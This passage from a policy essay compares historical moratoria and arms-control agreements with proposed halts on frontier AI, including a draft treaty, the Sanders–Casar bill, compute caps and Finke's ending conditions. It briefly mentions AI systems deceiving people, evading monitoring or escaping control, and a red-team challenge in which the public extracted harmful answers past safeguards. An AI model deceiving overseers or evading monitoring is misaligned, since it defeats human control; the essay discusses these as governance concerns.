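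A right to inspect is not enough if nobody uses it. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a party demand a "challenge inspection" of another, but *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) reports that no party had ever held one.

### Numbers and rivalry

Few people could splice genes in 1974, but by 2018 a single scientist with private money could edit embryos. That difference helps explain why the moratorium on gene splicing held and the one on embryo editing did not.

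Restrictions with more participants sometimes hold better. Three countries joined the nuclear test moratorium of 1958, which broke, while five joined those of the 1990s, which have lasted. Dozens of armies have kept to the ban on expanding bullets. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) attributes the lack of biological weapons inspections partly to the number of governments and companies involved and the worldwide spread of research skills. But the United States stopped the verification protocol on its own in 2001.

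Whether a breach forces others to follow matters more than how many actors could commit one. When the Soviet Union resumed nuclear testing in 1961, the United States did the same within the month. When He Jiankui created two gene-edited babies, his experiment did not threaten other scientists, and nobody is known to have repeated it. *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy* (Egel and Vaynman, 2021) gives other examples in which arms control continued despite breaches. Syria used chemical weapons after promising not to, but few other states did the same. The United States negotiated the treaty on medium-range missiles while Soviet violations of earlier agreements were unresolved.

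Countries outside an agreement can also undo it. Scharre and Lamberth argue that treaties between Washington and Moscow came under strain after the Cold War because other countries had or were seeking similar weapons. The United States was worried about North Korean and Iranian missiles before it left the missile defence treaty, and about Chinese missiles before it left the medium-range treaty, which never covered China.

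### Clear lines and substitutes

Scharre and Lamberth think that clarity affects whether a restriction holds, and submarines are one of their main examples of a partial rule that collapsed in wartime. Between the wars, states agreed that submarines should warn merchant ships before attacking and provide for the crews' safety. This rule was clear enough, but submarines could not obey it safely, because one that surfaced to give a warning was easy to ram or shell. All sides therefore abandoned it in the Second World War.

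He Jiankui and the Soviet biological weapons programme showed that a clear restriction does not stop people who are determined to break it. Vague restrictions cause more trouble over marginal cases, such as tiny nuclear explosions or the coronavirus project that American officials exempted from the 2014 pause.

Most of the restrictions that held left people another way to get what they wanted. Armies could still use ordinary bullets and dazzling lasers, and biologists could still run most of their experiments. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) argues that chemical and biological weapons also have conventional substitutes for most military purposes, which made restraint easier. But the Soviet Union pursued germ weapons even though it had the same nuclear alternative as the United States. He Jiankui had a safer option in sperm washing, but he went ahead because he wanted to be the first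 to edit a baby.

A substitute can also be a result of the restriction, as computer simulation was of the American halt to nuclear tests.

None of the six explanations covers the improvement in relations between Washington and Moscow between the two test moratoria. In a recent book, Vaynman argues that political upheaval at home can make agreements between adversaries possible, according to New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"* (2026). The Soviet offer of October 1991, two months before the country broke up, fits that argument. But the nuclear powers also had less to learn from tests by then, so we cannot tell from comparing the two moratoria which cause mattered most.

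### Larger surveys

Scharre and Lamberth, who reviewed a much larger set of attempts to control weapons, from ancient India onward, also rank military value first. They judged the desirability of each attempt by weighing the weapon's usefulness against how horrible people think it is, and its feasibility by whether the rule is clear, whether states can obey it and check on each other, and how many of them have to agree. They count an attempt as a success if it restrained what states did, even with some violations or only for a time. By that generous standard, 29 of the 44 entries in their summary succeeded at least partly. Six failed, three were short-lived, three collapsed after the Cold War, and the outcome of the other three is unknown.

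They recorded whether each agreement was legally binding but not whether it had an end date. They concluded that legal status made little or no difference. States broke treaties in wartime, yet the United States and the Soviet Union, without any formal agreement, held back from deploying neutron bombs, which kill people but leave buildings largely intact. If legal force matters little, an end date may not affect compliance much either.

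Their verdicts depend heavily on how they separate one case from another. They list the 1899 ban on gas shells as a failure and the ban on poison from the same conference as a success, though Germany's critics argued that the chlorine attack violated both. They also judged the causes and outcomes themselves, whereas Koremenos used separate coders. They wrote in 2022, before any member had left the landmine ban and while New START was still in force.

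Matthijs Maas looked beyond agreements to technologies that people delayed or never built. He has described a list of about 160 candidate cases. The shorter selection in the Verfassungsblog essay includes the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states considered or began, most of which they abandoned. It also includes a bomb proposed by the physicist Edward Teller, with 670,000 times the power of the one dropped on Hiroshima. Maas found that a single country was more likely to show restraint when a technology would take a long time to develop, might not pay off and had no profitable uses along the way. Restraint was also more likely if one institution controlled the work or the public disliked it.

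Maas's list is useful because it includes cases that histories of treaties leave out, but it is provisional. Maas rates the strength of restraint subjectively and says many cases need further research. Some may not be restraint at all. For example, Maas attributes the decline of early electric cars partly to buyers who saw petrol cars as more masculine, but weak batteries are at least as likely a reason. Because the list covers only technologies that stalled, it also cannot show how often people tried to stop a technology and failed.

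### Easy promises and hidden breaches

A good record of compliance may only mean that states promised very little. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, compare treaties to school orchestras that lose most of their rehearsals but still make few mistakes because they switch to easier pieces. They measure a treaty's difficulty by how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it.

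Treaties that demand more need stronger enforcement. In one example, two countries start with tariffs of 100%. A treaty that cuts these by 5% is stable if each country can punish cheating for two periods. The deepest cut that any punishment can sustain is about 37%, and that requires the threat of permanent retaliation.

By this measure, the Biological Weapons Convention required little change from the United States, which had already renounced the weapons, and the laser ban required little from most countries. The naval treaty required much more, since the three biggest navies scrapped or cancelled dozens of ships.

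The same selection affects any comparison of permanent and temporary restrictions. States most readily give up a weapon permanently when they do not expect to want it, as with blinding lasers. When they think it may become valuable, they ask for an end date, as Crozier did for balloons. Permanent bans should therefore have the better record even if permanence itself makes no difference. In these cases they do not, but they have also been in force longer and so have had more chances to fail. The cases are too few and too varied to separate the two effects.

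More data may not show why a restriction held. In the first 50 years of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), only one country withdrew, and none built nuclear weapons while under the treaty and its inspections, according to CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* That could mean the treaty works, or that most of its members never wanted the bomb. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* counts 13 statistical studies of the question and reports that their results differ.

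Compliance is also not the same as success. Mathieu Poirier, a social epidemiologist who co-wrote a study of treaties' effects, answers "Not really" to the question in the title of Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*

Secrecy makes the record look better than it is. If Vladimir Pasechnik had not defected in 1989 and the Soviet Union had survived, the Biological Weapons Convention might now look almost as successful as the ban on blinding lasers. Someone could also have secretly broken the restrictions on laboratory work, since such breaches are much easier to hide than breaches of bans on battlefield use.

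Lists of restrictions also leave out proposals that were never adopted. At the Washington naval conference, Britain proposed banning submarines, but France and others refused. Because such bans never take effect, they aren't counted as failures, even though they often concern the weapons that governments want most.

### What duration changes

There is no good evidence in these cases that people comply better with a permanent ban than with a temporary one. Duration more clearly affects what happens when support fades. The balloon ban and New START were temporary and lapsed without anyone having to renounce them. The landmine ban is permanent, so the five countries that left had to give notice and defend their decision, which made leaving more visible but did not prevent it.

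An end date can also force a useful decision, as the Non-Proliferation Treaty's did in 1995, but only if the parties are ready to make one. The United States and the Soviet Union were not ready when the American nuclear test moratorium expired at the end of 1959. A short-term restriction can still last for years if it is renewed. Congress has renewed its one-year block on gene-edited babies for more than a decade.

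Evidence about very long halts is scarce. AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* reports that most historical examples of a worldwide pause lasted about 50 years, and argues that they are much weaker evidence about a halt of 1,000 years. The evidence about conditional moratoria covers far shorter periods. The three that have ended lasted between seven months and just over three years. Of those that have lasted longer, the one on edited babies was violated within three years, and the 1907 balloon ban never bound most of the countries that were building aircraft.

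## How long the proposed restrictions on frontier AI would last

Proposals to restrict frontier AI include a permanent ban, several conditional moratoria and a pause of at least six months. None of them is in force.

| Proposal | What it would restrict | How long it would last |
|---|---|---|
| Open letter, March 2023 | Training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | At least six months |
| Hawley bill, September 2025 | Advanced systems, which would have to undergo federal testing | Seven years unless renewed |
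| Public statement, October 2025 | Developing superintelligence | Until scientists broadly agree it is safe and the public strongly supports it |
| Draft treaty, November 2025 | Large training runs and some AI research | Until the danger has passed, perhaps decades |
| Data centre bill, March 2026 | Building data centres | Until Congress passes a law to protect the public from AI |
| Sanders–Casar ban, September 2026 | Superintelligence, and systems with any of six warning signs | No end date |
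| Sanders–Casar pause, September 2026 | Work on systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations | Until a new department is fully staffed and has set rules |

### The six-month pause of 2023

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published an open letter asking AI developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Developers would use the pause to agree on safety rules that outside experts would check. The letter called on governments to impose a moratorium if developers did not stop quickly. More than 30,000 people signed, including the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio and the entrepreneur Elon Musk.

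No leading developer announced a pause. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in April that the company was not yet training GPT-5, but he criticised the letter and did not commit to waiting for any set period. In May Google said it was training Gemini, and it later reported that the model had beaten GPT-4 on most standard tests. Musk announced an AI company, xAI, in July. By late September, when the six months would have ended, no government had imposed a pause either.

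Unlike the biologists of 1974, most of the people who could have stopped the riskiest AI work in 2023 did not sign a letter calling for a pause, and their companies were competing for customers. Nobody started a pause, so the 2023 letter is poor evidence about whether a short one would hold.

### Halts that would end on a condition

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. Tens of thousands of people signed it. The statement set two conditions for lifting the prohibition: "broad scientific consensus" that developers would build superintelligence "safely and controllably", and "strong public buy-in".

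These conditions closely resemble those in the 2015 summit statement on gene-edited babies and have the same weakness, because nobody is responsible for deciding when scientists and the public agree. Agreement among scientists also looks a long way off. In a 2023 survey, 38% of the respondents from top AI conferences saw at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction if AI came to outperform people at every task. Public support might come sooner, or it might fluctuate.

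Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) outline a possible treaty for such a prohibition in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that wants a worldwide halt. The United States and China would lead a coalition of states and govern the agreement through an executive council that could later admit others.

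The treaty would ban any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would be unrestricted. By the paper's estimates, the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times as much compute as the upper limit allows, and a free model that OpenAI released in 2025 took about five times as much. To enforce the limits, governments would track AI chips and forbid anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. People could keep using existing AI systems.

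The treaty would also restrict research into better training methods, mainly because the halt might have to last a long time and a limit on compute alone would get weaker every year. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. After five years at that rate, a training run at the legal limit would produce a system that would take 243 times as much compute to train today. Inspectors would have to watch ever smaller groups of chips, and eventually home computers.

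The agreement would last until AI development was no longer "catastrophically dangerous". Possible conditions for lifting it include a years-long record of solving problems in alignment (making AI systems reliably act as people intend), a consensus that the methods would work on superintelligence, strong controls on misuse, and a single AI project under global monitoring. Leaders might also want to deal with unemployment or the concentration of power first. The paper leaves the exact terms open, and Finke's scheme for ending an AI agreement is an attempt to specify them.

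Scher and colleagues considered a shorter halt and accept that five years might reduce the risk substantially. But because nobody knows how hard alignment is, they would rather plan for a long halt that leaders could later cut short. A treaty that lasts too long is safer than one that ends too soon, because states that want to extend an expiring treaty may not agree in time, as with New START. However, governments would have to accept restrictions that may last for decades, and Koremenos's work suggests that states this uncertain about the consequences will want an end date. Scher and colleagues also acknowledge that the agreement might not last, since leaders who suspected a secret project elsewhere might abandon the treaty and build superintelligence themselves.

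The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in March, has a simpler condition. It would stop the construction of new data centres until Congress passes a law that protects the public from the dangers of AI. AI companies now benefit when Congress cannot agree on a law, but the moratorium would give them a reason to want one. The bill went to the Senate commerce committee.

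### The Sanders–Casar bill

On 3 September 2026 Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced a bill that combines a permanent ban with a conditional moratorium. They introduced it on 23 September as the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493 in the Senate).

According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), the ban covers building or deploying superintelligence. The bill counts AI as superintelligence if it outperforms people mentally in most fields or at most tasks, or if it could plan and carry out humanity's destruction or loss of power.

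The first definition had been broader three weeks earlier. Sanders and Casar's summary of 3 September, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered any system that could "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range" of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. OpenAI released its Astra model the same day, and its president, Greg Brockman, said that Astra might qualify as artificial general intelligence (Axios, *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*, 2026). That term usually means AI that equals human reasoning, so the earlier definition might have banned Astra. The later definition makes that less likely because it requires a system to exceed people in most domains.

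The bill would also ban developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning a trait that "could lead to" superintelligence. It lists six such traits, including the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceive people, and modify its own functions.

The temporary part of the bill would pause work on systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations, ten times the limit in the draft treaty. Companies could still train a model with as much computation as DeepSeek-R1 used. The pause would begin at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Companies would then need a charter to build or sell advanced AI. They would have to submit plans before development and get final approval before public release,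 according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

Violators could face up to 20 years in prison, a penalty the sponsors compare to existing ones for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. In their September summary, the sponsors also threatened companies with a "corporate death penalty", which usually means forcing a company to dissolve.

#### When would the pause end?

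Like the 2014 pause on pathogen research, this pause would end once an institution exists, whether or not the danger has passed. The ending condition is also easy to manipulate. Congress would have to fund the department and the Senate would have to confirm its head, so opponents of AI could prolong the pause by delaying the funding or the confirmation. A president who disliked the pause could end it early by hiring a small staff, calling the department complete and issuing weak rules.

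Delay seems likely even if nobody obstructs the department. The 2026 policy on dangerous pathogen research came out more than ten months late, even though the officials who wrote it already had offices, budgets and decades of earlier rules to work from.

The permanent ban would be easier to end than one in a treaty, because a later Congress could repeal it without notice or any other country's consent. Opponents would still need a majority in both houses, usually 60 votes in the Senate to end debate, and either the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto. The yearly block on edited babies, by contrast, lapses if Congress leaves one clause out of a spending law.

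#### Prospects in Congress

The bill faces "long odds" in a Republican-controlled Congress that has struggled to agree on milder rules, according to an AP report in Fortune, *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026). Several employees of AI companies support it, including Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI. Unless it passes before the current Congress ends in January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

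In an interview released on 11 November, Casar proposed a narrower "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build better AI systems. He thought some Republicans might support it. He said it would stop the practice until people had better control of the situation, which sounds more like a conditional moratorium than a permanent ban.

Britain has a bill too. Perrigo (2026), in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, describes both bills as part of a wider campaign by lawmakers who fear that AI will escape human control. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, so a British ban would matter more than the size of the country's AI industry suggests, although Google could move the work abroad.

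### Testing and approval instead of a ban

Other bills in Congress would let companies keep developing AI but restrict what they release. Senator Josh Hawley's bill of September 2025 would give the Department of Energy 90 days to set up a testing programme for the most advanced systems. Developers that did not take part would face fines of at least $1 million a day, according to Legisletter's *S. 2938*. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it, according to Quiver Quantitative. Within 360 days, the energy secretary would have to propose a plan for longer-term oversight.

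The end date in Hawley's bill makes the less cautious outcome the default. If Congress does nothing in the seventh year, the duty to submit to testing would end, however powerful AI has become. The ban and the approval rules in the Sanders–Casar bill would continue if Congress did nothing.

The two approaches also reflect different assumptions about when AI becomes dangerous. Requiring approval before release protects the public from a finished product, but a company could still use a dangerous system internally or lose control of it during testing. The Sanders–Casar bill covers internal use and requires plans before development begins, but it would also stop research that might have proved harmless or useful. A third bill, the Stop Rogue AI Act, is far less restrictive than either. It would have a federal agency publish guidelines for deploying AI agents, which would be voluntary, according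 to Common Dreams.

### Should governments ban superintelligence before it exists?

Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, wants governments to prohibit superintelligence now "instead of waiting for another warning shot" (Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*). The draft treaty gives technical reasons to act soon. Developers cannot reliably predict when a system will become dangerous, so a government that waits for proof may act too late. Controlling training is enough only until someone has trained such a system. After that, governments would have to control every computer that could run it, which is much harder. Companies also keep buying chips that inspectors would later have to find.

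Blinding lasers offer some support, since campaigners stopped an American weapon just before the army received it. But few American officers wanted that laser, whereas governments and investors very much want more capable AI. The 1899 ban on gas shells is a less encouraging precedent because its drafters, like lawmakers who ban superintelligence, had to define something nobody had built. The bill's list of warning signs, though, gives lawmakers another way to identify superintelligence if their definition misses it.

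### Permanent or temporary?

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the AI industry, agrees with much of the Sanders–Casar plan and has wanted an AI agency since at least 2023. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026) accepts that the United States may need a pause, perhaps for several years, until people have much better ideas about regulation and alignment. But he opposes a ban that is both permanent and unilateral. His objection makes sense if the main danger is that people don't know how to build superintelligence safely, since researchers might one day learn how, and it could then do enormous good.

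Supporters can reply that Congress could repeal the ban if that happened, and that a temporary halt would expire or end under pressure from companies. Even so, Marcus has the better argument about permanence. The October 2025 statement and the draft treaty express at least as much concern about superintelligence, yet both set conditions for building it. The permanent ban sets none, so researchers would not know what evidence might reopen the question. Some supporters also do not seem to need the ban to be permanent. Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer who expects the current path to end in catastrophe, called a ban a positive change "for the foreseeable future".

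Marcus's claim that the plan is unilateral is weaker. The ban would bind only the United States at first, but the bill would require the government to seek international agreements against superintelligence, and Sanders has urged Trump to negotiate one with China.

### Does the ban cover AI already in use?

Del Schlangen argues in Reason, a libertarian magazine, that the bill would criminalize today's AI. The sponsors said in their press release that current models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and can get around restrictions to hack into computers. Both abilities are on the bill's list of banned traits. Schlangen also cites METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, which estimated that Anthropic's models were recently improving about twice as fast as in an earlier period, mostly because the company used AI in its research. The criminal penalties apply to reckless violations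 as well as deliberate ones.

The usual reply addresses the charge that the definition of superintelligence is vague. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, whose view appears in Resistbot's petition *Support the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, points out that many laws regulate categories whose limits need expert judgement. He argues that by the time anyone could prove a system was superintelligent, it might be too late to act. This is a good defence of the definition, but it does not answer Schlangen's complaint that the list of traits is too broad.

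If Schlangen is right, the bill's temporary pause would in effect be permanent for the most capable systems. The pause is supposed to end once the department has rules, but the ban on precursor traits has no end date, so a model that can automate AI research would still be illegal afterwards. On this reading, companies would also be breaking the law by keeping the models they have now.

Casar says that the bill would not pause all AI, and he looks forward to medical breakthroughs from the technology. According to the sponsors' summary, the new agency would also supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, so a company might be able to make an illegal model legal by removing them. That may be hard for a skill as general as AI research, which depends on the same coding and reasoning that customers pay for. The Biological Weapons Convention avoids this problem with its general-purpose criterion,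 which judges biological agents by their intended use, whereas the Sanders–Casar list judges systems by what they can do, whatever their purpose. Violations of the list are therefore easier to prove, but it covers far more legitimate work.

### Would a halt give China the lead?

The Trump administration's main objection is that AI is a race. On 22 September 2026, the day before Sanders and Casar introduced their bill, Trump said that "whoever wins superintelligence wins" and that the United States was leading China "by a lot". He also told the United Nations General Assembly that he opposed any "globalist scheme to control" AI. If superintelligence would give one country a decisive advantage, a government that gave it up while its rivals did not would be trusting them with that power.

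Scher and colleagues partly agree, estimating in 2025 that an American pause would gain only about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. They estimated that if both countries halted but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, it would probably gain a couple of years. By these figures, a purely American ban would delay superintelligence but not prevent it, which is a serious problem for the Sanders–Casar bill if China does not follow.

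Sanders questions whether there is anything to win. He argues that it is irresponsible to let the companies build more advanced systems if their leaders admit that they are losing control of the ones they have. A country that builds a superintelligence it cannot control gains nothing by being first. Trump's claim of a large lead also weakens the case for rushing, since a country that is far ahead is in the best position to stop for a while and negotiate.

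Casar has a weaker reply. Roll Call reports that when some in the industry objected to a mandatory American pause without an international agreement, he said that no other industry sets safety rules by its own tolerance for risk. That is a fair point about voluntary promises, but it doesn't answer the objection, which was about China.

Some people who take the danger seriously would start with an agreement between the American and Chinese governments. Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, wants one on basic inspections and safety standards. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI, praised Sanders and Casar for raising the subject but called for a "more measured approach". Three weeks earlier he had urged Trump and Xi Jinping to reach an "enforceable, verifiable" deal. Such a deal would address the objection about China better than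 a domestic ban. But the United States would need something to offer in the talks. A pause that continued only if China joined would give it more to bargain with than a permanent ban it had already imposed.

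## Which design features carry over to frontier AI

A limit on frontier AI can borrow features from the older restrictions on biological weapons, laser weapons and recombinant DNA, but AI differs from those technologies in ways that affect which features will work. The most obvious difference is money. In 1974 nobody had found a commercial use for recombinant DNA. Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023, according to *Our latest work*, a page from the research group Epoch AI.

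Private companies do most of the frontier AI work, so no funding agency can stop it by withholding grants. Their systems are already widely used, and the technology is changing fast. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four measures it examined.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics of the comparison point out that AI has uses across the economy, is hard to detect and is developing unpredictably. Hatz answers that it is also useful to learn which nuclear policies would fail for AI. One close parallel is in physical inputs. A nuclear bomb needs scarce material, and frontier training needs thousands of specialised chips, which a few suppliers make and companies house in large data centres.

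Some developers now want limits, unlike the leading companies in 2023. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower gains in capability. Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he still described a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". He wants speed limits instead, and outside evaluators working inside the companies.

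### Purpose, capability or compute

The Biological Weapons Convention's general-purpose criterion, which bans germs based on their intended purpose, carries over to frontier AI only for deliberate misuse. A similar rule would cover people who build AI to attack others. But the main fear about superintelligence is that developers with peaceful aims will lose control of it, and a rule about intent would not cover them.

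A limit on capability targets the danger more directly. American policy on pathogen research already works this way, by listing outcomes that an experiment must not be likely to produce. Finke suggests that an accurate capability limit, such as a ban on systems that can copy themselves or carry out cyberattacks on their own, might not need an ending condition. But nobody has yet defined such abilities in a way that a determined developer could not get around. Developers also learn much of what a system can do only after training it.

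A limit on compute avoids that problem because a company knows roughly how much it will use before it starts training. The closest precedents are the tonnage limits on battleships and the 150-kiloton limit on underground nuclear tests. But compute is becoming a worse guide to what a system can do. In December 2026 the Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that the company had trained most of that year's Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. The Chinese news site IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Anthropic once backed 10²⁶ as a starting point for regulation and has argued for 10²⁵ since June.

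OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed a different measure, pretraining loss. This is how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training, so a lower loss is better. Companies would adopt common limits and promise not to cross each one until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, welcomes the idea but points out that scores are hard to compare because they depend on each company's data and on how its software divides up text.

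In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) replies for Anthropic that loss does not measure anything a model learns in the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, which teaches it to solve problems and write code. According to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 model but also scored lower on Anthropic's internal scale of ability (137 against 149). A limit on loss would therefore have stopped the weaker model first. Kaplan also warns that companies could make their loss look worse without weakening the model, and that they would shift effort to reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce misbehaviour.

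Older limits also shifted activity to what they still allowed. Navies barred from building battleships raced to build cruisers, and countries barred from testing bombs in the atmosphere tested them underground.

Numerical limits carry over, but they shouldn't be the whole rule. A compute threshold is useful for deciding which companies must submit to testing, and what those companies may do next should then depend on the test results. The tests could measure a finished model's overall ability, its skill at evading monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research, all of which Kaplan wants to track alongside loss.

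### How fast a fixed cap loosens

A fixed cap on compute becomes weaker every year because developers learn to do more with the same amount. Suppose better algorithms and data divide the compute needed for a given ability by g each year. After T years, a training run at a cap of C operations achieves what would take C × g^T operations today. If g is 3 and T is 5, for illustration, that is 243 times C.

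The illustrative figure of 3 matches one estimate, in *The Price of Progress* (2025), which inferred it from the falling price of using open models. The newest general estimate is much higher. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), Anson Ho's best guess is about 10, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. The table applies these numbers to the draft treaty's cap of 10²⁴ operations.

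| g | Basis | What a run at the cap is worth after five years | Cap needed by then to prevent any gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Low end of Ho's range | 32 times as much | 3.1 × 10²² |
| 3 | Illustrative | 243 times as much | 4.1 × 10²¹ |
| 10 | Ho's best guess | 100,000 times as much | 10¹⁹ |
| 50 | High end of Ho's range | 312.5 million times as much | 3.2 × 10¹⁵ |

To prevent any gain, governments would have to divide the cap by g every year. At a g of 10, the cap would fall within two years to 10²² operations, below which the draft treaty does not monitor training. At a g of 3, this would take just over four years.

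Enforcement would also get harder. If an Nvidia H100 chip averages 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 40% of its rated speed, then 16 of them would need almost five years to perform 10²⁴ operations. Sixteen is the most the draft treaty would let anyone keep outside a monitored site. At a g of 3, they would reach the lowered cap in just over a week. At a g of 10, a single chip would reach it in seven hours. One chip would reach the cap implied by the last row of the table in eight seconds, which is a good reason to doubt that progress could continue at that rate for five years.

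Other estimates vary widely, partly because they measure different things. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a range of 2 to 6. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts g at about 6 across all models and about 9 among the most advanced. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from MIRI, the institute behind the draft treaty, measures the yearly fall in the minimum compute needed to match an existing level of ability. It gets 16 or 60, depending on how it averages the data. That kind of progress matters most when the goal is to keep latecomers from reproducing existing systems.

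A cap might itself slow algorithmic progress. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that the biggest improvements of the past decade helped large training runs far more than small ones. If so, part of the measured progress came from scaling up, and a cap would prevent that part. Epoch AI converts the paper's results to a factor of about 2.2 a year for runs of 10²³ operations. At that rate, a training run at a fixed cap would after five years still match one using about 55 times as much compute today. But the paper's experiments used at most 10¹⁸ operations, so applying the results to a real cap requires extrapolating far beyond them. The draft treaty's restrictions on research could lower g further if governments could enforce them.

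The latest data suggest past estimates of g may be too low. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that the loss of OpenAI's models has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Larger training runs could explain some of that, so the faster decline is not a direct measure of g. Even so, it would be irresponsible to fix a cap for five years on the assumption that g will stay at 3.

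### Finke's plan for ending an AI agreement

The draft treaty lacks ending conditions, and in July 2026 Finke, a researcher at ETH Zurich, described how they might work. Finke assumes that NATO members and China have agreed to a cap on training compute, that some weaker states have stayed out, and that no party can remotely shut down another's data centres. The parties would comply mainly to protect their reputations and raise the cap in steps as they satisfied the ending conditions.

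Six of the eight agreements in Finke's survey concern weapons. One of them, the 2017 nuclear weapons ban, requires a year's notice to withdraw and does not let a party leave while it is at war. The other two are the Paris climate agreement and the ozone treaties, which Finke counts together as one agreement. Parties to the Paris Agreement could not give notice of withdrawal until it had been in force for three years, but the United States has still done so twice. No country has left the ozone treaties.

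Since none of the eight offered a model, Finke graded seven approaches on four criteria. Accuracy carries the most weight and is how well a condition tracks the real danger, even if companies or campaigners try to manipulate it. The others, in descending order of weight, are how much freedom the condition leaves each state, how easily everyone can tell whether the parties have satisfied it (verifiability), and whether it has worked before.

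| Approach | Accuracy | Verifiability | States' freedom | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ending condition | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A single global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
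| Conditions agreed later | Not graded | Not graded | High | Medium |

The grades are one person's judgement, and some are debatable. Finke rates the precedent for having no ending condition as low in the text but medium in the table. Finke also grades an absence of incidents as high for verifiability, while admitting that it can be unclear whether an AI system or its user caused the harm. Someone who wanted to keep the cap could also cause incidents on purpose.

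Progress in preparedness, meaning both safety research and society's ability to cope with AI, is the only approach rated high for accuracy, but it is also the hardest to define. The parties could ask a council of experts whether the danger has passed, but governments might disagree with the council about which dangers matter. The parties could instead require a technical result, such as a mathematical proof that a system is safe or a full account of the internal features that produce its answers.

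A third option is to require that testers be unable to get harmful answers from a capable system. Finke describes an experiment in which testers spent about 3,000 hours attacking a system's safeguards, and none got harmful answers to all ten test questions. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people did so within five days. A committee that relaxed a cap after the first round would have made a mistake.

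Finke therefore proposes to impose limits on AI first and settle the conditions for ending them later. This reverses the order states followed on ozone, where they signed a convention in 1985 that committed them to study the ozone layer and agreed binding limits two years later in the Montreal Protocol. Finke reverses the order because AI moves much faster. A new organisation would spend five years working out the ending conditions, which would have to address rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and social upheaval. The parties would then have to accept these conditions. If they could not agree, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. Any party could leave on four months' notice, citing extraordinary events.

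### Testing the plan against the record

The record supports Finke's decision to give a named body the job of writing the conditions. The 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA worked partly because it came with a call for a meeting to write the safety rules. The 2015 statement on edited babies put nobody in charge of setting conditions, and the "broad societal consensus" it required still hasn't been reached. Finke also gives the final decision to governments rather than to the people who want to resume the work. By contrast, American health officials wrote the policy that let them resume funding dangerous pathogen research, and under Pachocki's proposal each AI company would judge its own progress. Finke's arrangement carries over to frontier AI, but AI needs a judge with no financial stake in the decision.

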